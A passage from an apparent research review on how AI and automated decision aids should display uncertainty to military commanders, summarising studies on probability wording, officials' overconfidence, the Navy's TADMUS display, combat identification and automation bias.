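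The official lists worked least well at the ends of the scale. The Canadian analysts put "remote chance" at 23% on average, slightly higher than their figure for "very unlikely", whereas the American band for "remote" is 1% to 5%. Their answers varied so much that the average is unreliable, but that variation also means an adviser who writes "remote" to mean 3% can't count on a trained analyst to understand it that way.

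The meaning of a probability word also depends on the subject. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when it described the chance of triggering an avalanche. The lowest answer was 8 slopes in 100. If forecasters consider even a 10% chance of an avalanche high, they may use "likely" to convey how worried to be more than how often avalanches happen. Officers discussing incoming missiles may use the word in the same way.

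Official phrases can also be unclear. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports that in a public quiz about probability phrases, answers varied most for "realistic possibility", a term from the British scale.

### Printing the number beside the word

An agency that wants to keep using verbal probabilities can print the official probability range next to each one, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested this in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each person read eight sentences from American intelligence reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the author meant. Some saw only the words, while others could open a table of the official ranges, hover over a word to see its range, or read the range in brackets.

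| Format | Best estimates inside the official band | Overlap between reader's range and official band |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 59% | 32% |
| Link to a table | 64% | 39% |
| Pop-up on the word | 65% | 40% |
| Band in brackets | 82% | 66% |

The overlap score is lower when a reader's range is too wide, too narrow or in the wrong place. If a reader gives 1% to 15% for a band of 5% to 20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points out of the 19 they cover together, so the overlap is 53%.

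The table and the pop-up helped little because people seldom used them. Fewer than half of those given either feature used it even once, although the pop-up group got instructions about it. During an engagement, a watch officer would probably be even less likely to open a legend.

Putting the numerical range in brackets in the same sentence worked much better, but 18% of readers' best estimates still fell outside that range. Readers also agreed less about "unlikely" than "likely". The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". This is a problem for an aid that has to restrain a bold commander, because it would need to warn that a plan is "unlikely to succeed".

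The order of the word and the number matters too. Jenkins and colleagues compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]" in an experiment described in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. People gave most weight to whichever part came first. When the word came first, they more often chose outcomes at or beyond the end of the possible range, as if "unlikely" meant "almost never". When the number came first, their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one.

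There is also a case for leaving out the probability word. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that probability words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers do the reverse. An aid meant to give both a probability and a recommendation would be clearer if it stated each explicitly, as in "45% chance of success; recommend holding back".

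### When officials make the estimate

All these experiments asked people to interpret someone else's estimate. Friedman and colleagues also asked officials to make their own estimates, and using numbers did some harm in that task.

The 208 National War College students and 1,561 online respondents answered 35 questions each. Most were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. A few required forecasts, such as whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would be dead or living outside Syria within six months. Each person answered either in percentages or by choosing one of seven terms, from "remote" to "almost certain".

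To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers divided the percentage scale into seven equal bins, one for each term. They then replaced every answer in a bin, whether a word or a number, with the average percentage that people had given in that bin for that question. The Brier scores of officials who used numbers were 14% worse than those of officials who used words. This method assumes that people used the words as instructed, which they may not have done. Other ways of converting words to numbers reduced the gap to between 6% and 11%.

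Overconfidence explains why officials who used numbers scored worse than those who used words. Their answers were on average 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for officials who used words. Someone who is fairly sure might write 95% but, given a list of phrases, choose "very likely", which also covers lower probabilities. The gap was largest among the weakest estimators. It shrank from 14% to 5% when the worst-scoring quarter of officials was excluded, and there was no reliable difference in the better half.

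An AI aid makes the estimates and the commander reads them, so the hostage experiment is the better guide to how a commander might react to a percentage on the screen. Officials are overconfident when they write numbers, but the aid may not be, so their overconfidence may not be a good reason to replace the aid's numbers with words.

But a commander with an aid still has to make some estimates. The aid may give a 0.7 probability that a contact is hostile and leave the captain to judge how far to trust a lookout who reports fishing nets on deck. A service might also require captains to record their own probability before they override the aid, to check later who was right. A captain who is fairly sure may then type 95%, which will look the same on the next screen in the chain as a 95% from a calibrated system. Labelling each number with its source would help. Having people choose from a few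 broad levels, while the aid keeps its exact figures, might help too.

### How far officials overstate what they know

Friedman, in the 2025 study of officials from NATO countries and their partners, measured this overconfidence on a much larger scale. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials in 19 classes at four military colleges made 63,130 estimates. About three quarters of them were serving officers. Each official judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The calibration of their numerical answers was poor:

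| Probability that officials gave | Share of statements that were true | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 22 points |
| 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| 90% | 57% | 33 points |
| 95% | 62% | 33 points |

When officials claimed to be completely certain, with an answer of 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman graded the officials' answers with the Brier score, on which lower is better. Answering 50% to every question earns 0.250, and picking whole percentages at random earns 0.335 on average. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

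The statements the officials considered more probable were true more often, but their overconfidence worsened their scores more than their knowledge improved them. For example, the statements they rated at 90% were true 57% of the time, so their average squared error on those was 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9² = 0.354. If they had said 57%, it would have been 0.245. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

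The officials' expertise seems to have done little to prevent overconfidence. When volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large public forecasting project, said they were 95% sure, they were right about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the officials. The comparison is rough because the questions differed. But online respondents who took the same survey as one National War College class were about as overconfident as the officials in the whole study.

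Officials who answered in words were still overconfident. Statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time. This is consistent with the 2017 finding that numbers make the problem worse, since people can be overconfident in both formats but more so with numbers. The two studies appear to share the 2015 National War College class, so they are not fully independent.

The Canadian intelligence forecasts that Mandel and Barnes scored are harder to reconcile with the surveys, because the analysts were slightly too cautious. Friedman suggests that an organisation may restrain its members' overconfidence and even overcorrect it. The Canadian analysts were writing real intelligence forecasts, while the survey respondents were making quick individual judgments. A staff with a week to prepare an assessment may do as well as the Canadians, but a captain with a few minutes will probably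 perform more like the survey respondents.

#### A lean towards "true"

The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were judging. Friedman asked some of them, for example, how likely it was that the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two questions should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such pairs, they added up to 110% on average, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 pairs.

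By this measure, officers asked whether a contact is hostile will give a higher probability of danger than if they were asked whether it is harmless. Friedman recommends considering several possibilities at once, and an aid could encourage this by showing "hostile 0.7, fishing boat 0.2, other 0.1" instead of the first figure alone. The bias appeared in people making estimates, though, so the experiment doesn't establish that such a display would help people reading them.

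### Two minutes of training

Friedman also tested a brief remedy for overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 officials, chosen at random, spent about two minutes reading an explanation that earlier classes had been overconfident, with a graph of the results. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who did not see it. Almost all of the improvement came from less extreme answers.

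This is a good result for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. They took the survey immediately after the training, so it is unknown whether the effect would last until an officer's next command.

Friedman advises officials to treat something they believe likely as closer to 60% than 90%, and to correct other people's advice in the same way. This is sensible when the advice comes from an overconfident colleague, but it could do harm if officers applied it to a calibrated aid. A captain who read the aid's 90% as 60% might fail to prepare for an attack. Officers who train with an aid should therefore see both their own calibration record and the aid's.

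### Confidence as a guide to waiting

In 2007 a rating of "low confidence" helped persuade President George W. Bush not to strike what looked like a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. As Friedman and Zeckhauser recount, CIA director Michael Hayden told Bush that the reactor was surely part of a weapons programme, but gave that judgment only low confidence because he could find none of the programme's other parts. Bush's policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat. Analysts also believed that the reactor was years from producing weapons material, so there was time to keep watching. Israel destroyed the site later that year.

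Hayden's "low confidence" described the evidence, but a reader could have taken it differently. Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish three meanings of confidence: how much reliable evidence supports the estimate, how far reasonable analysts disagree about it, and how much it might change with more investigation. In August 2016 they tested whether 223 students at the National War College would treat the three differently.

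The students judged a hostage rescue, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist leader and a restriction on air travel after a reported plot. In the hostage scenario, analysts gave either a 60% or a 75% chance that the hostages were in a particular compound. The analysts also said whether they had little or much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed significantly or minimally, and whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment. Each of these details varied at random.

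All three kinds of confidence affected the answers, with no training in what they meant. Reliable evidence mattered most when students judged how hard the decision would be to defend to the public. The chance that an estimate would change had at least twice as much effect on their willingness to wait as on any other answer. Average support for gathering more information, out of 7, was:

| | Investigation could change the estimate | Investigation would not change it |
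|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagreed significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagreed little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Students wanted to wait when more investigation could change the estimate, whether or not the analysts agreed. When it couldn't, they were noticeably more willing to act if the analysts agreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser see this as a sensible two-step rule, in which people first consider how much they could learn by waiting and, if that is little, then consider whether the experts agree.

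The second step could cause trouble for a commander with several aids. If one aid gives 0.9 and another 0.5, and further search wouldn't bring them closer, waiting for them to agree wastes time, and the target may move. The students may have assumed that discussion would settle the disagreement, which is reasonable for human analysts but less so for two fixed programs processing the same data. An aid that shows what would reduce its uncertainty, as British analysts do, should therefore also show when nothing would reduce it.

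In Friedman and Zeckhauser's other experiment, 1,000 online respondents made political forecasts and rated their confidence in each of the three senses. They gave the same rating for all three only 17% of the time, which suggests that the single high, moderate or low rating used by intelligence agencies would lose information. If an aid combined the three senses into "moderate confidence", a captain could not tell whether to send a helicopter, look for a second opinion or act. However, Friedman and Zeckhauser did not compare their three statements with a single rating.

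### When the commander has something to gain

The officials in these surveys would not be rewarded for approving the raid or punished for delaying it. A reward for boldness could remove much of the hesitation that numbers produced. If numbers lowered the apparent chance of success from 0.61 to 0.52, a commander with a threshold of 0.60 would no longer approve the raid, but the bold commander from the earlier worked example, whose threshold was 0.40, still would.

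Numbers would still limit how far such a commander could stretch the advice, because nobody can defend reading "20%" as 45%. This limit should matter more when the reader has a motive to misread. The surveys gave respondents no such motive, so their results may understate the value of numbers for a bold commander.

The surveys also gave people time to read a full account of each proposal and, in the hostage study, a list that repeated all the odds. A captain with a contact closing at 25 knots may see only one figure and a coloured symbol, and has no time to consider three kinds of confidence. The surveys attributed the estimates to intelligence analysts and military officials, and officers may trust a machine's 65% either more or less than they would trust an analyst's.

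## Command-and-control experiments on displaying uncertainty

Since about 1980, engineers and psychologists have studied how to show uncertainty to commanders who have little time to read. Their field is called command, control, communications and intelligence (C3I). It covers the systems and staff work that commanders rely on to learn what is happening and give orders. In most of their experiments, the researchers put people in front of a map, a radar picture or a simulator and record what those people remember, decide or do.

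### Where uncertainty enters a command decision

The field emerged because new sensors and weapons were producing information faster than a staff could sort it. Wohl (1981) argued in *Force Management Decision Requirements for Air Force Tactical Command and Control* that commanders needed extensive but selective automation to decide in time. Athans, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, called for major advances in the theory of how people in a command system make decisions together when each sees only part of a situation that changes while they discuss it.

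Wohl divided a tactical decision into four steps: stimulus, hypothesis, option and response. An invented example from a warship shows what can be uncertain at each one:

| Step | Example | Possible doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Radar shows an aircraft descending towards the ship | Is the reading correct and current? |
| Hypothesis | It is an attacker, an airliner or a friendly patrol plane | Which explanation is true? |
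| Option | Warn it by radio, send a fighter to look, or fire | What would each action achieve? |
| Response | The captain gives an order | Will the crew carry it out in time? |

The response changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. If the aircraft turns away after a radio warning, the captain learns something about what it is.

An advisory that reads "hostile, 0.7" gives the captain a probability for the hypothesis but no information about what a warning or a missile would achieve. Rewarding boldness mainly affects which option the captain chooses. It could also affect which hypothesis the captain accepts, if a captain who wants to fire stops looking for other explanations after finding one that justifies firing.

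### Computed odds or the evidence itself

C3I researchers disagreed about what an aid should give the commander. One school, which came from decision analysis, wanted the aid to calculate the odds and rank the options. Suppose one in five aircraft on a route is hostile, so the odds that a given aircraft is hostile are 1 to 4. An aircraft descends towards the ship, which is four times as likely if it is hostile, so the odds become even. It also fails to answer an electronic identification signal, which is three times as likely if it is hostile, so the odds rise to 3 to 1. But it is flying inside a civil airway, which is three times as likely if it is harmless, so the odds return to even. If the three clues are independent, the aid should show a 0.5 probability that the aircraft is hostile. It can then weight the gains and losses of each option by that probability.

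The argument for this approach is that people do such arithmetic badly, especially when they have to account for how rare attackers are. The approach also makes a staff write down beforehand how much they value success and failure.

The other school followed the psychologist Gary Klein, who interviewed fire commanders in the 1980s and found that experienced ones rarely compared options. They recognised a familiar kind of fire, which brought a usual response to mind, then imagined carrying it out and changed or dropped it only if they foresaw a problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. In a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993), Marvin Cohen argues that decision aids should support better versions of the strategies people already prefer.

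A designer from this school would show the captain the descent and the missing reply on one side, the airway on the other, and the unproven assumption that the aircraft is armed. A captain who sees only the figure of 0.5 can't tell that the clues conflict, that the aircraft is only assumed to be armed, or that checking its position against the airway might settle the matter.

Naval officers seem to work much as Klein described. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, cite an analysis of how ships' captains and their tactical officers assess a situation. In 87% of information exchanges, the officers matched events to ones they had met before, and in 12% they built a new story to explain the events. They chose 94% of their actions by recognising which standard tactic applied.

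People work this way, but that doesn't prove they should. Unlike a fire, an enemy might try to deceive a commander, for example by imitating an airliner. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a leading critic of expert intuition, agreed that intuition deserves trust only where situations are regular enough to learn from and people find out whether they were right. Fire commanders usually find out within minutes, while a captain may serve for twenty years without facing a real air attack.

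The two approaches can be combined, because a calculation doesn't have to end in one number. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that automated identification must convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance. Its model can assign weight to "hostile", "harmless" and "could be either". Evenly split evidence about a contact puts half the weight on "hostile" and half on "harmless", while no evidence puts all of it on "could be either". When someone has to decide, both contacts get a 0.5 probability of being hostile, but until then the captain can see whether the evidence is split or missing.

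People also handle different kinds of uncertainty differently. In *Coping with Uncertainty*, Lipshitz and Strauss (1997) analysed 102 accounts by decision makers of their own decisions under uncertainty. People who didn't understand a situation mostly tried to learn more, those who lacked particular facts mostly made assumptions, and those torn between options weighed pros and cons. Some suppressed the uncertainty. An aid's list of assumptions should help most when facts are missing, and its computed values should help most when the options are hard to separate.

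### The Navy's evidence display

The main attempt to build a display on Klein's principles was the US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which followed the Vincennes shootdown. It dealt with a single ship defending itself against aircraft in crowded coastal waters, and specifically with the commanding officer and the tactical action officer in the ship's combat information centre.

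In early tests, experienced teams using existing equipment made mistakes that more accurate probabilities would not have prevented. Officers confused contact 7003 with contact 7033, or remembered a descending aircraft as a climbing one. Some kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of what they learned later. Morrison and colleagues therefore rearranged information the ship already had. One panel plotted an aircraft's height and range over time and showed how far its weapons and the ship's could reach. Another showed the standard actions for that kind of contact and when to take each one. In the design they describe, alerts give an event's age instead of its clock time because officers wanted to know how old the information was.

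The "Basis for Assessment" panel best fits Klein's approach. It listed the evidence for and against the current threat assessment, what was unknown, and what the captain had to assume to accept the assessment. The designers hoped that a captain who saw "carries a weapon" listed as an assumption would send a friendly aircraft to check.

Eight expert teams tried an early version of the display in a simulator. Each team worked through four peacekeeping scenarios, two with the display beside its usual equipment and two without the display. Each scenario presented many ambiguous contacts in a short time. With the display, teams identified more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, though not late, when the threats may have been obvious anyway. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They talked less, mainly because they no longer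 had to ask each other for basic sensor data.

These results show that the display improved on the Navy's equipment of the time, but they don't settle the argument between the schools. No team used a display of computed probabilities for comparison, and the new system itself assessed threats and ranked contacts. The experiment also couldn't separate the effects of the individual panels. The panel most like a score used coloured squares to show how closely a contact matched known threats. Officers disliked it and the designers dropped it, which is mild evidence against scores, though the squares may just have been poorly designed.

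The display seems to have improved defence without making captains more aggressive. Teams issued no more warnings than before and aimed fire-control radar at no more aircraft. Both acts are provocative, and some experts who scored the runs thought a captain with a clear picture might sensibly hold back from provoking an aircraft. But the experiment offered no reward for boldness, so it can't show whether an ambitious captain would have been as restrained.

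### What a commander reads in a hurry

Observers checked once a minute whether the officers were attending to the TADMUS display, and found that they were in 66% of the checks. The officers mostly used the graphical panels in the upper half, which they could read at a glance. They used the evidence list less, although they rated it helpful for ambiguous contacts when there was time, and for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral craft. Hasty captains might therefore skip the evidence list, even though it was the panel most likely to restrain them.

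Under time pressure, people generally work faster, look at less information and switch to simpler rules. Morrison and colleagues didn't compare crowded scenarios with slower ones, so they couldn't measure how large these effects were on their simulated ship. Still, a hurried captain seems more likely to read a short line next to the contact's symbol, such as "against: inside civil airway", than a full list elsewhere on the screen.

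Pictures can also save reading time when the uncertainty concerns a place. A submarine's passive sonar gives the direction of another ship, but the crew has to estimate its range. Kirschenbaum and Arruda (1994), in *Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information on Command Decision Making*, gave submarine officers four such problems and described the uncertainty either in words or graphically. The graphic version led to better range estimates only when the ocean was noisy and the system had modelled the conditions properly. The officers' confidence didn't reliably differ between formats. A picture probably helps when the uncertainty is large and the software has modelled it correctly.

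St. John, Callan and colleagues (2000), in *Tactical Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested pictures on 28 Marines. Each studied a map with 14 enemy units for five minutes and then drew from memory where the units were and where they would be in six hours. The study map gave the forecast in one of four ways:

- no forecast, so that the Marine had to infer it
- a written forecast, with directions and distances
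- a dotted arrow along the most likely route
- a "blob", an outline of everywhere the unit might reach

Marines who saw arrows or blobs remembered the direction of movement better than those who read the forecast as text, and those who saw arrows also remembered the distance better. No format improved recall of a unit's exact future position. The sample was small, and St. John and colleagues measured memory, assuming that better memory leads to better decisions.

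Many of the Marines suggested showing both the blob, for where a unit could go, and the arrow, for where it would probably go. This has an advantage for a bold commander, because the arrow alone makes it easy to plan an ambush on one road and forget the other.

### Marines who could act or wait

St. John and colleagues then ran an experiment on decisions, giving 120 Marine officers and senior sergeants three short battle problems, each with a map and a choice of three plans. In each problem, one plan suited a small enemy unit, one suited a large unit, and the third was to wait for more intelligence. The Marines either knew the unit's size, got a best guess such as "possibly a battalion, but probably a regiment", or saw a question mark.

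The Marines chose to wait about a third of the time, although their doctrine emphasizes speed. Those with little command-post experience waited more often as uncertainty grew, but the more experienced half made much the same choices at every level of uncertainty. Rank and years of service did not predict this difference. Uncertainty had no detectable effect on how long either group took to decide.

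St. John and colleagues see time in a command post as a way to develop decisive officers, whom the Marine Corps has long valued. The Marine Corps Association's *Cultivating Intuitive Decisionmaking* treats speed as the main advantage of intuition and notes that inexperienced leaders under extreme pressure tend to wait for as much information as they can get.

But the experiment can't show that the experienced Marines decided better, because all three plans were reasonable and nobody scored them against an outcome. An officer who chooses the same plan whether the enemy is a battalion or unknown may have found one that works in both cases, or may be ignoring the uncertainty. *Using Tactical Decision Games* (2025) notes that the best choice in such games can depend on a player's tolerance for risk, and that quantitative ways of measuring decisions under this kind of uncertainty are still limited.

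The threshold for "experienced" was also very low, at the median of 14 days in a command post. Among officers alone, the median was 45 days and the result was similar. St. John and colleagues tested each group separately and reported no direct test of the difference between them, so the contrast is less secure than it looks.

If experienced officers do pay less attention to uncertainty, though, the surveys of war college students may overstate how much displaying it would restrain a seasoned commander. A bold, experienced commander might need more than a question mark, perhaps a line stating which decision would change if the unknown unit turned out to be a regiment.

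### Telling people how reliable the aid is

The experiments described so far concern uncertainty about the enemy. A commander may also doubt the aid itself, and Canadian defence researchers tested whether it helps to state how reliable the aid is. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification*, summarises their work on a device that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. A laser on the rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

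What a missing answer means depends on what share of the targets that don't answer are enemies. Suppose the share is 80%, and that shooting a friend is exactly as bad as sparing an enemy. The odds that the target is an enemy are then 4 to 1 before the soldier looks at its uniform and weapon. The soldier should hold fire only if those look more than four times as typical of a friend as of an enemy. If the share is two thirds, the odds are 2 to 1, and the uniform and weapon need only look more than twice as typical of a friend. If shooting a friend is worse than sparing an enemy, the soldier should hold fire on weaker evidence that the target is a friend in both cases.

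Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands used this reasoning to measure reliance in an experiment published in 2009. Twenty-four people played a soldier in a computer simulation, with aids of different reliability and with no aid. Half were told how reliable the aid was. The researchers compared how readily people shot in each condition with how readily they should have. The people who were told the reliability adjusted their reliance more appropriately than the others, who had trouble estimating it.

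By comparing two levels of reliability, this measure can also separate the effect of rewarding boldness from reliance on the aid. A soldier who gets credit for shooting will shoot more readily however reliable the aid is, while one who relies on the aid will shoot more readily when its warnings are more dependable. Counting how often someone follows the aid can't separate the two.

Users also have to be able to connect the reliability figure easily with the identification. In a later experiment that Bryant describes, people relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability was part of the identification display rather than shown separately. A graphic that faded as reliability fell helped them tell friends from enemies.

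A general warning of danger helps less. In another of the Canadian experiments, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village, sometimes after being told to expect a threat. The warning made them more willing to call someone hostile without making them better at telling who was. They reported more hostile people, but their detection of real ones didn't improve significantly, and there was a marginal increase in friends and civilians mistaken for enemies.

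#### Confidence that changes with the case

A commander can't tell from an overall reliability figure which cases deserve suspicion. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that might show this. They used a neural network that helps pilots detect and respond to ice on an aircraft. Misjudging where the ice is can be disastrous, because recovering from a stall caused by ice on the tail requires roughly the opposite actions to recovering from one caused by ice on the wings.

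Thirty instructor pilots flew 28 landing approaches each in a simulator. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, and half also saw its continually updated confidence in its current judgment. The pilots who saw the updates stalled less often and better estimated the system's accuracy. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

That last result matters most for a bold commander, who may commit to an attack early and then resist changing course. Seeing confidence fall from 0.9 to 0.6 gives the commander a reason to reconsider, which a single figure at the start can't provide. But the display only helps if confidence falls when the system is less accurate. Pilots also had a strong reason to get it right, because they aren't rewarded for boldness when they risk a stall.

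### Status or recommendation

A mistaken decision aid usually does less harm if it reports what is happening than if it tells the commander what to do. In a 1990 experiment by William Crocoll and Bruce Coury, people identified aircraft in a simulated air defence task with the help of status information, a recommendation or both. When the aid made a mistake, performance fell least among those who had only status information.

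Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder found much the same in an icing simulator in 2001. They gave nine pilots a display showing where the ice was, nine a display showing what to do about it, and nine no aid. Both displays helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, both groups did worse than the pilots without an aid, especially those who had received commands.

In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman ran the test closest to a commander's task. Eighteen people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. They worked by hand, with an aid that organised the relevant information, or with one of three aids that also suggested pairings. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time. When the more reliable aids made a mistake, all three kinds of suggestion reduced accuracy more than organised information did. With the less reliable aids, both suggestions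 and organised information reduced accuracy.

Status displays do less damage probably because they leave a step for the person to do. Someone who has to turn "ice on the tail" into an action may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should. But this step takes time, and if the aid is good enough, the time or the extra mistakes may cost more than they save. Suppose people with a status display decide correctly in 90% of cases when the aid is right and 60% when it is wrong, and people with a recommendation do so in 95% and 30%:

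| Aid is right in | Correct with status | Correct with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of cases | 81% | 75.5% |
| 80% of cases | 84% | 82% |
| 95% of cases | 88.5% | 91.75% |

With these invented figures, recommendations are the better choice when the aid is right in more than about 86% of cases. That threshold would be higher if the aid failed in the most dangerous cases, as it might if an enemy tried to deceive it.

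The participants in these experiments all wanted the same result as the experimenter, unlike a commander who gains from attacking. A status display leaves the choice of action entirely to the commander's own threshold, so in the earlier worked example, a correct report of a 0.50 chance of success would lead the bold commander to attack against the force's interest. A recommendation to hold back would at least give the service something to compare with the commander's order. Status displays therefore protect well against a mistaken aid but do little against a biased commander, and a service has to decide which problem it expects more often.

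A possible compromise is for the aid to show the status and its evidence first, then a recommendation along with the threshold used to reach it. A captain who disagreed with the aid could then see whether they disagreed about the facts or about the acceptable risk. The order might matter too, because a captain who reads "fire" first may look only for evidence that supports firing.

### Retests with newer systems

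Most of these experiments used small groups and simulated aids whose mistakes the researchers had planned. Later work supports the finding about recommendations. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. This problem was most likely when aids went beyond analysing information and selected an action.

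Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, had already found that professional controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but that their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. Controllers also felt more able to work without the aid when it was imperfect than when it was reliable.

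Researchers have returned to the soldier's problem with software that detects targets in images instead of relying on a transponder's reply. Unlike the older system, it can detect people who carry no device. According to Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, later work involving Jamieson found that such software helped soldiers shoot better, especially when they knew how far to trust it, which fits the 2009 result.

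*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System Performance* (2025) tested two ways of showing an AI system's uncertainty about targets on a digital military map. One printed the probabilities in a label beside each target, and the other showed a dot that users had to hover over to see the details. The experimenters paused a simulated battle at decision points to check what users understood, and users with labels understood the situation best. The sample was small, but the result agrees with the earlier finding that few readers open a table or pop-up.

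*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use and Corresponding Attitudes* (Short, 2026) describes a larger, civilian test of the value of seeing the underlying data. In two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, people were asked whether to close a school because of expected snow. The forecasts were 70% or 90% reliable and came with or without the raw data. The errors came from unpredictable weather in one experiment and from the algorithm's miscalculations in the other. According to the title, reliability, transparency and the type of error all affected how people used the forecasts. A commander may reasonably react differently to a forecast that failed because the enemy changed his mind than to one that failed because of a software fault, but a log that records only "wrong" would not distinguish between them.

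Combat pilots may soon face the same choice with much less time than a school official. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) examined recommendations to fighter pilots who control uncrewed combat aircraft during complex missions. Whether to act or wait has received less attention. No comparable study seems to have retested the Marines' choice with a current AI aid, or the TADMUS evidence list against a calibrated probability. Either experiment could use officers who believe that a superior will see how boldly they acted.

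## Experiments on following and rejecting AI advice

Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how often people follow automated advice too readily and how often they give it too little weight, first with cockpit automation and more recently with AI advisers. Results differ on which error is more common, largely because the experiments present the advice in different ways. Busy people often follow an aid that prompts them before they have formed a view, even if it is wrong. People who answer before seeing the advice mostly keep their answer, even if the advice is right.

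### Prompts that contradict the instruments

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes five experiments on students. In one, 80 students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't.

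The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Overlooking an event because the aid didn't announce it is an error of omission, and following a wrong instruction is an error of commission. Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, while students without one overlooked 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

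Those percentages became well known, but the students with the aid still did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the students without it. They got 94% of events right when the aid worked properly, compared with 82% for the unaided students. That gain outweighed their losses on the twelve events where the aid failed, of which they got 47% right. If these rates stayed the same, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on more than about a fifth of events.

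Airline pilots made the same mistake in a realistic simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). They saw a false message that an engine was on fire. Although researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, nearly all of them shut the engine down. They then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not justify doing so.

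People might follow a wrong prompt because they don't look at the instruments, or because they look but trust the computer more. To find out which, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft whose computer indicated a problem with one engine while its gauges indicated a problem with the other, and told them how reliable each source was. The students showed no general preference for the computer and mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. She concludes that the students in the simulator had not checked their gauges. The evidence is indirect, because the students imagining the scenario did not have to operate a joystick or act quickly, but it suggests showing the conflicting reading beside the advice.

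Telling people to check doesn't seem to work. In another of the experiments, 144 students used the simulator alone or in pairs. Instructing them that they must verify the aid's directions made no significant difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen or adding a second crew member. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on missed events.

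#### A preference for doing something

Skitka also suspected that the students had followed the aid because it recommended action. She asked 61 students to imagine a nuclear power station where the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether to shut down the reactor. They chose to shut it down a little over two thirds of the time, whichever source indicated a shutdown. The students gave some weight to reliability but clearly favoured acting.

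Shutting down a reactor is the cautious choice, though it looks like boldness without any reward for it. In a similar story about a car with possible engine trouble, students preferred to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood, but not when stopping was dangerous. An attack is more like stopping in the dangerous neighbourhood, so these results are poor evidence that people lean towards attacking. They do suggest that a captain may obey an alarm to take cover more readily than an all-clear.

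### What people have to answer for

In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether students would make fewer of these errors if they had to justify their performance afterwards. The students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance, but not when they were accountable only for their speed or their work with the joystick. Similarly, a service that judges its captains by how fast they act may give them no extra reason to check an aid.

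Professionals are harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

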